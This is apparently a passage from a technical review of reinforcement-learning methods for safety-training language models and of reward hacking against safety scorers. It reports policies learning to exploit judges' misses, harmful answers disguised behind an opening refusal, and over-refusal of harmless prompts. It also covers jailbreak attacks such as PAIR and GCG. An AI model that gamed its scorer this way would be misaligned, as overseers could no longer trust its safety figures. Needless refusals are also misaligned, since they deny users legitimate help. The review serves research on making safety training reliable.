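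| Stage (%) | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but it then scored lower on all three tests than it had before learning to reason. Every training example contained the same few words of thought, so the model may have learned to stop thinking early. The drop in test scores also varied a lot between models. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the GPQA score of the third model, LIMO, by 8 points and didn't reduce its harmful answers.

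These losses are a warning about a recipe in which the safety data contained no mathematics or ordinary requests and nothing penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to avoid the loss, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically avoid the loss, since Qwen3-4B scored lower on GPQA under the hybrid reward.

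### TARS

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, designed TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) to keep a model reasoning during safety training. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, and briefly trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful prompts. They then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. The prompts were a mix of harmful requests, ordinary requests and ambiguous ones, which are harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound dangerous. The reward was:

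reward on a harmful prompt = f × s, where s = 1 if h < 0.1, otherwise 1 − h

reward on a harmless or ambiguous prompt = f × σ(g)

Here f is 1 if the response marks the start and end of its reasoning correctly, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer for several kinds of harm, and h is the highest of these scores. The term g is a general reward model's score for how well the answer does what the user asked. Neither the moderation service nor the reward model receives the reasoning as input.

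Taking the highest score prevents good scores elsewhere from diluting one serious violation, which could happen with Sparrow's average over rules. The threshold of 0.1 suits GRPO particularly well because answers with harm scores of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 all get a reward of 1, so normalisation can't magnify the differences between them.

The formula needs no weight to balance safety against helpfulness, because only one of the two rewards applies within any group. The balance depends on the share of harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues tried five shares from 10% to 90%, and found that a higher share made the model safer, but it also refused more often and reasoned less.

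When trained only on harmful prompts, the model collapsed into refusals, much as Qwen3-4B did under the safety-only reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts prevents this because refusing them scores badly, and the reasoning they encourage carries over to harmful prompts. Adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals further without making the model less safe.

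The benefit of splitting the reward was less clear. When the researchers used the general reward model on every prompt, the trade-off between safety and refusals was nearly the same, but the results covered a narrower range. Separate rewards therefore mainly gave developers more choice, including safer models for those willing to accept more refusals.

TARS achieved a better trade-off than supervised training, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning. The test used HarmBench requests under four attacks. In one, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Among responses that closed their reasoning properly, TARS resisted PAIR 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the supervised model. Another attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that triggers harmful text, and Kim and colleagues aimed it at the start of the reasoning. Only 69% of TARS's responses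 then closed their reasoning, compared with 92% for the supervised model, but TARS was still safer overall.

TARS started from a model that didn't yet reason at length, so this experiment provides little evidence about the safety tax. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the method on three DeepSeek reasoning models. Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose by 0.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but fell by 2.0 points for the 7-billion model and 0.8 points for the 14-billion model.

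### When the safety signal fades

As the first section explained, uniform groups give GRPO no safety signal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* argues that mixed groups, with both safe and unsafe responses, become rare as training makes a model more consistent. If each response is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses is mixed is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

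If each response is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses is 99% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.05 and only 8% for p = 0.01, when the model most needs correcting. In a preliminary experiment, half of the groups contained only unsafe responses.

Some trainers also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied. In an entirely unsafe group, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act on the policy. Among those unsafe responses, the ideal policy is then

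π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^α, where α = KL weight / (KL weight + entropy weight)

The two weights are equal in the experiments, so α is 0.5. If the starting model writes one harmful response 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the new shares are 75% and 25%. The model's responses become more varied but no safer. This second problem doesn't arise without an entropy bonus.

The proposed method, Beacon, changes the training in four ways:

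1. It pairs the response with the highest advantage with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the three-quarters of pairs with the largest gaps, so a group of eight loses its two middle responses.
2. For each harmful prompt, it also trains the model to imitate a stored safe response, including the reasoning. This provides a gradient even when every sampled response is unsafe.
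3. It uses the reward mentioned earlier, which is safety alone on harmful prompts and a minimum on harmless ones. The minimum is the lower of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty. A needless refusal with scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.7 earns 0.6, while a good answer with 0.9 on all three earns 0.9.
4. It adds an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts, which holds the model closer to its original behaviour there.

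The stored responses come from ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues developed as an alternative to policy gradients. They tell a model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then keep the responses that a guard model classifies as safe. They then fine-tune the model on these responses, with the instruction removed, and on its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

The next table compares these methods on two 8-billion-parameter models. "Harmful" is the average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and "reasoning" is the average over four math and science tests.

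| Method (%) | Qwen3: harmful | Qwen3: XSTest refusals | Qwen3: reasoning | DeepSeek: harmful | DeepSeek: XSTest refusals | DeepSeek: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 2.0 | 78.1 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 63.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |
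| Beacon | 2.1 | 1.2 | 80.6 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 67.9 |

Plain GRPO lowered the DeepSeek model's reasoning score by 4.4 points, almost as much as DirectRefusal did, and made the model refuse a quarter of XSTest's harmless prompts. Beacon avoided both problems. Beacon also appeared to improve Qwen3's reasoning, but this result is less convincing. Every method, even DirectRefusal, raised Qwen3's GPQA score from 51% to at least 58%, so the original score may partly reflect a formatting problem that any fine-tuning corrects.

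Tests of Beacon on Qwen3-8B with some parts removed show how it avoids refusing harmless requests. With only the filtering and the stored responses, the model refused 14.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding the reward for harmless prompts lowered this to 6.6%, adding the extra KL penalty instead lowered it to 7.8%, and adding both lowered it to 1.2%. The safety figures from the same tests are harder to trust, because one average error is reported as 2.36% even though the 14.4% refusal rate, which is supposed to be one of its four equal parts, would alone contribute 3.6 points.

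### Restarting from unsafe reasoning

Beacon helps when a model almost never responds safely. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite case, a model that only occasionally responds unsafely. A guard model checks the reasoning as the policy writes it. When the reasoning turns unsafe, the method saves the text so far and later has the policy continue from there. Restarting from these points should produce groups with both safe and unsafe responses more often than starting from the original prompt does.

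The reward depends only on the final answer. An answer to a harmful prompt earns 1 if it is safe, and an answer to a harmless prompt earns 1 if it is safe and not a refusal. All other answers earn 0. The scorer of the reasoning determines where practice begins but doesn't contribute to the reward. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 91.3% of answers to WildJailbreak's harmful prompts were safe after this training, compared with 70.5% after training with the same algorithm without restarts. The model also recovered in 23.5% of tests in which a harmful line of reasoning was disguised as a harmless one, up from 3.0%.

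### Rewarding the reasoning directly

SAVeR² gives the reasoning its own scores. GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning identifies the harmful intent, whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content, whether they agree, and whether the answer offers useful safe advice. The reward is the sum of the four grades.

To protect reasoning ability, Sun and colleagues also train on mathematics, code and other problems, and calculate separate gradients for safety (g_s) and reasoning (g_r). If the two point in conflicting directions, so that g_s · g_r is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

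g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

For example, if the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−1, 2), the correction changes the safety gradient to (0, 2), removing the part that would have undone progress on reasoning. The correction guarantees no loss of reasoning performance only for very small steps and on the reasoning problems used in training.

In the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correction raised the MATH500 score from 90.6% to 93.1%, about the same as before safety training. But the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, so the method didn't eliminate the loss in capability.

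On a benchmark that checks whether reasoning identifies the risks in a request, the same model scored 24.6% before training, 27.3% after GRPO with a single safety score and 77.9% after SAVeR². The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 improved from 38.0% to 73.0%, but its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points.

### Comparing the methods

Four of the methods have results for the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each cell gives the percentage before and after safety training.

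| Method | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Refusals, XSTest | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon | 53.2 → 16.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 49.6 → 51.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 53.2 → 35.4 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 90.2 → 91.9 | 49.6 → 51.3 |
| Self-ReSET | 51.9 → 8.7 | 8.8 → 3.6 | 91.0 → 91.1 | 51.9 → 52.9 |
| SAVeR² | 46.8 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 42.0 | 92.8 → 93.1 | 56.7 → 56.7 |
| SAVeR² with extra harmless prompts | 46.8 → 4.4 | 3.0 → 10.0 | – | – |

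The version of SAVeR² with the best safety and reasoning scores refuses 42% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training on harmless prompts that look dangerous cut this to 10%, but Sun and colleagues report no mathematics scores for the version trained this way.

Differences between rows from separate studies may reflect the set-up more than the method. All these studies tested STAR-1, a supervised method, on this model. It left 47.9% of answers to StrongREJECT harmful in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but 1.9% in Zhang and colleagues' and 1.0% in Sun and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices, which usually changes a model less than training all its parameters. Beacon used the same technique, so its weaker result here doesn't show that Self-ReSET is the better method.

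### Where supervised training does as well

Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and they show that policy gradients aren't always necessary. In the experiments on Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe was much safer than plain GRPO and reasoned about equally well. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe took about 3 hours, including generating the data, while GRPO took 21. ThinkSafe's safety error, averaged over the three harm tests and XSTest refusals, was 29.7%, against 37.0% for GRPO, although GRPO scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning. Adding a KL penalty on harmless prompts lowered ThinkSafe's safety error to 26.4% and brought its reasoning score almost level with GRPO's. The GRPO reward in that experiment covered only safety and format, so a reward that also measured helpfulness might have done better.

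The reasoning in ThinkSafe's examples appears to matter for both safety and reasoning ability. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the refusals, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's combined safety error rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which DirectRefusal's fixed, short reasoning did damage.

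Supervised training also works well on plainly worded harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave safe answers to 92.4% of HarmBench's requests after supervised training with STAR-1, and to 85.1% after training with Self-ReSET. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the STAR-1 model gave safe answers to only 75.0%, compared with 91.3% for the Self-ReSET model. The STAR-1 model also refused 26% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

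ThinkSafe also depends on the model already being able to refuse when told a request is harmful. That may be why it did so well on Qwen3-8B, which answered only 4.5% of StrongREJECT's prompts harmfully before training, and why it reduced harm less than GRPO did in the DeepSeek model, which started at 54%.

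## What happens when the model learns the scorer's mistakes

Every safety reward depends on a scorer that makes some mistakes. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses even when the scores are wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward by shifting towards responses that the scorer rates too highly. Over-optimisation begins when further training still raises the score but makes the responses worse.

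### Why training finds the errors

Suppose that 60% of a starting model's answers to harmful requests are harmful and caught by the scorer, 38% are safe, and 2% are harmful but scored as safe. The reward is 0 for a caught answer and 1 for the other two kinds, and β is 0.25. At the optimum given by the KL formula, caught answers fall to 2.7% of the total, but missed harmful answers rise to 4.9%. Missed answers get the same reward as safe ones, so their probabilities rise by the same factor.

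A task reward makes this worse. If harmful answers earn an extra 0.5 points for doing what the user asked, harmful answers that the scorer misses reach 24% of all answers. The scorer was right about 98% of the starting model's answers, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs, in which the reward tracks quality well across the model's usual outputs but is highest for a rare output that is the worst of the three.

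Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops during training. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the annotators. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies against the smaller models with PPO. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. The large model's score followed the curve

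true score = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It returns to zero at e times that distance, so a policy that moves to about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence has lost the entire gain.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, only half of each extra point of score is real improvement. Under the paper's assumptions about the noise, this slows progress but never reverses it. The second is that the policy starts to write responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model scores these less reliably. The researchers think this explains most of the decline. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

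### When the errors are missed harm

A safety scorer's false alarms make the policy less useful by teaching it to avoid harmless responses. Its misses let the policy keep harmful responses, and the scorer's own figures then show an improvement. All the confident errors of the commercial judge Jev were misses, as the section on scorers showed.

A policy learns to exploit a scorer's mistake only if it triggers that mistake often enough during training, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scorers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows this in mathematics, using a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the required box around it. One policy began to exploit the judge at step 150, after about 300 such answers had been rewarded. Another wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. Harmful answers that the scorer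 misses are usually easier for a policy to find, because a model that still answers harmful requests will produce some by chance.

The task reward also affects how often harmful responses missed by the scorer survive. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested this without training a policy. For each of 714 harmful prompts, they sampled up to 256 responses, removed those that Llama Guard rated unsafe and kept the remaining response with the highest helpfulness score. HarmBench's classifier rated 9.1% of the chosen responses harmful when there was one sample per prompt. With 256 samples, the figure rose to 13.4% under one helpfulness model but fell to 6.8% under another. The filter and samples were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how highly each helpfulness model ranked the harmful responses that Llama Guard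 had let through.

### One judge, six rewards

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B against Jev for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts, and the rest were borderline or ordinary.

The basic reward on a harmful prompt was 1 − p, where p is Jev's probability that the response gives harmful help. Other prompts earned 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal. Five variants each changed part of this:

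1. The yes/no reward was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
2. The second-opinion reward used GPT-4o mini's verdict whenever Jev's confidence was below 0.93.
3. The verdict-only reward used GPT-4o mini's verdict on every response to a harmful prompt.
4. The helpfulness variant added a helpfulness score on the borderline and ordinary prompts.
5. The WildGuard variant replaced Jev's probabilities with those of the open guard model WildGuard.

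Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, judged the responses during training but had no influence on the reward. A response counted as missed harm if one of these reference judges rated it harmful and the training judge had confidently passed it. Lee and colleagues then tracked two quantities:

share = missed harmful responses / all harmful responses

amount = missed harmful responses / all responses to harmful prompts

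The share of harmful responses that the scorer misses can rise simply because training removes the ones it catches. In one Llama run with the basic reward, Qwen3Guard rated 10.3% of responses to harmful prompts as harmful in the first 50 steps and 3.0% in steps 150 to 299. The share of these harmful responses that Jev missed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, but the missed responses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts.

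Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, with or without the helpfulness term. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the share rose in nine of them, while the amount fell in all eleven, significantly in seven. Measured with gpt-oss, the amount fell in ten. So training against Jev's probabilities seems to have raised the share of the remaining harm that Jev misses without raising the amount.

The table shows the Llama results, with two runs for each reward. The missed harm column shows how much harm was missed, according to Qwen3Guard, in the first 50 steps and in steps 150–299. The other columns describe the model after 300 steps. "Wins" is how often gpt-oss preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on AlpacaEval.

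| Reward | Missed harm (%) | HarmBench attack success (%) | Refusals, hard OR-Bench prompts (%) | Wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 by definition |
| Probability | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 4.0; 15.3 | 25.6; 15.7 | 22.7; 34.1 |
| Yes/no | 2.41 → 3.93; 2.00 → 3.74 | 16.3; 16.7 | 9.0; 24.0 | 27.5; 33.9 |
| Second opinion | 1.58 → 2.59; 1.65 → 2.27 | 2.3; 9.7 | 49.7; 39.3 | 17.0; 26.2 |
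| Verdict only | 1.67 → 2.71; 2.17 → 2.60 | 6.0; 7.7 | 29.7; 31.5 | 25.3; 33.1 |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47; 1.43 → 0.47 | 1.7; 3.3 | 42.8; 22.9 | 59.4; 53.2 |
| WildGuard probability | 0.27 → 0.21; 0.16 → 0.21 | 4.0; 6.3 | 59.1; 19.6 | 40.3; 45.2 |

The helpfulness term gave the best result on both harm and quality. Answers from the model trained with it averaged about 310 tokens, compared with 444 for the starting model, so the term did not simply reward longer answers. Its effect on refusals is unclear, because refusals of borderline prompts rose in one run and fell in the other.

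The results for Qwen were weaker. With the helpfulness term, HarmBench attack success fell from 24.0% to 2.7% and 11.7%, but the trained models won only 44.1% and 46.5% of comparisons. They refused 70.2% and 26.6% of the borderline prompts, up from 17.9%. Results also varied widely within runs. In one verdict-only Llama run, attack success was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300, so testing only the final model would have missed this instability.

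### Probabilities and yes/no verdicts

Only the yes/no reward significantly increased missed harm as measured by Qwen3Guard, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. Attack success on HarmBench still fell by about 12 points in both runs, so this reward would have looked moderately successful on that benchmark alone.

This is probably because a yes/no reward treats all passed responses alike. Suppose Jev passes all eight responses in a group, giving one harmful response a 5% probability of harm and the others 1%. The yes/no reward is 1 for all eight, so it provides no gradient for GRPO. The probability reward is 0.95 for the harmful response and 0.99 for the others, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns that small gap into a large penalty. This division can also magnify noise, as the first section showed, but here it helps as long as the small differences contain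 some information about harm.

The experiment fits this explanation. On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards under the yes/no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues also point out that in the remaining groups, rewards varied much more under the yes/no reward, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 against 0.06. That probably matters less, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation.

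A threshold inside a graded reward could have the same drawback. In TARS, the method for reasoning models, the threshold of 0.1 protects against noise but also removes any pressure against harmful answers that score 0.05.

The evidence against yes/no rewards comes only from Llama, since Lee and colleagues did not try Jev's yes/no verdicts on Qwen. Under the verdict-only reward, which also gives 0 or 1, missed harm rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but none of these changes was significant. In a breakdown made after the experiment, the increases on Llama under the yes/no, second-opinion and verdict-only rewards were significant only for medical and mental-health prompts. Under the yes/no reward, missed harm on those prompts rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs. As measured by gpt-oss, there was no significant change on those prompts.

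*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for graded scores. Guard models tend to output probabilities close to 0 or 1, which barely reflect how serious a violation is. The paper therefore trains a reward model on stricter and more lenient versions of the same safety guideline, so that its score also reflects severity. The paper reports that policies trained with this reward model balance safety and helpfulness better. But its claim that existing guard models cannot serve as rewards is too strong, given that using WildGuard's probabilities as a reward cut Llama's attack success from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%.

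A judge that compares two responses can also distinguish between them when a yes/no judge would give both the same verdict. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) favours comparative judges for safety training, although direct comparison can increase dialect bias (see the section on scorers).

### Where the judges and annotators disagree

In the WildGuard runs, the measured change in missed harm depended on the reference judge. Measured by Qwen3Guard, missed harm stayed at around 0.2% of responses. Measured by gpt-oss, it rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard rated only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. StrongREJECT scores were also worse than the starting model's in both runs, which supports gpt-oss's ratings,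 but no human checked these responses.

Two annotators checked 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Of these, 60 were responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, had rated unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60 (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%), so Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated how much harm Jev was missing.

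The human labels are uncertain too. The annotators agreed only weakly (see the section on scorers), and one designated annotator's answer settled each disagreement. If a harmful label from either annotator counts, the figure rises from 13.3% to 33.3%. The two annotators never agreed that a confident miss was harmful, so many of these responses may be borderline cases on which careful readers differ, rather than obvious dangers the judge missed.

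The audit also covers only the end of training, so it can't confirm that missed harm fell. The conclusion that it fell depends on the two reference judges, which agree only moderately with each other. It would be wrong if training had also taught the policy to write harmful responses that both judges miss. The audit found little sign of this, since only about 0.1% of the responses that Jev and Qwen3Guard both passed were harmful after weighting. But that estimate appears to rest on two harmful responses.

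### Adding or replacing scorers

Using several scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models in a group tended to reward the same superficial features. In one task, a policy trained against a group quickly learned to write shorter outputs with fewer numbers.

Safety judges can also miss the same harmful responses. The annotators labelled as harmful 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the rest. The second-opinion reward never sent such responses to GPT-4o mini anyway, because Jev was confident about them. Where Jev was unsure, GPT-4o mini caught 7 of 9 harmful responses but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. These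 false alarms may explain why the policies trained with its second opinion refused so many borderline prompts.

Developers can also retrain the scorer on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b d log k to the true score. At the distance where the true score peaks with one round, four rounds would raise it about 2.4 times as much.

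*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models and general instructions. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and most methods improved little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to repair. Averaging the scores of all the reward models did no better than using the newest one, although combining helped larger reward models more.

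There is less evidence on updating the scorer during safety training. Safe RLHF retrained its cost model in every round but also changed the prompts and labels, so its results don't isolate the effect of retraining. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) updates an attacker, the policy and the evaluator in turn.

A new version of a commercial judge doesn't necessarily fix old errors. Lee and colleagues rescored their 4,324 test items with the next version of Jev, which confidently missed 29 of 267 harmful responses, compared with 30 for the previous version. The check cost 14 cents, so developers have little reason to skip it after an update.

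### Staying closer to the starting model

A stronger KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards the scorer's errors, but it also limits how much it can learn. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early, and the true score at a given distance was the same with or without it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, suggest how far a policy should go. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

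√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 increases log M by only 58%, so even a large dataset justifies only a modest increase in distance. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not use policy gradients.

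Wachi and colleagues derive a limit for safety filters. Let κ be the share of harmful responses among those from the starting model that pass the filter. For any policy that writes only responses the filter passes, the harmful share is at most

κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

where C is the average, over the policy's responses, of how many times more likely each has become relative to the starting model's passed responses. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is about 11%. With C = 1 the policy hasn't moved at all, and 1% of its responses are still harmful. Staying close therefore prevents a small error from growing very large but does nothing to correct it.

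In two Llama runs of the Jev experiment, Lee and colleagues made the KL penalty ten times as strong and halved the usual learning rate. Missed harm fell from 1.69% to 1.04% in one run and from 1.57% to 1.09% in the other, and the models won 37.0% and 35.5% of comparisons with the starting model. Overall, 5.9% of responses to harmful prompts were still harmful late in training, compared with 3.0% and 4.0% under the normal settings. The stronger penalty seems to have preserved a little more quality and left more harm in place, but the lower learning rate may also have contributed.

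### Judges kept out of training

Researchers now commonly test models with a judge that did not supply the reward. *DACE* (2026), for example, trains against Qwen3Guard and has GPT-4o rate the finished model's responses to attacks on a five-point scale. A separate judge can reveal errors peculiar to the training judge, but it can also miss the same harm as the training judge, as happened in the WildGuard runs. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend two reference judges and a human audit.

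In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an auditor to detect responses that exploit a fixed reward model. A policy searches for weaknesses in the reward model, and the auditor learns to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's internal activations. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others. The method needs a policy that finds the relevant weaknesses first.

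Human audits can find errors that every automatic judge shares, but they need many labels when harm is rare. If 0.1% of a policy's passed responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. A developer would need to sample about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
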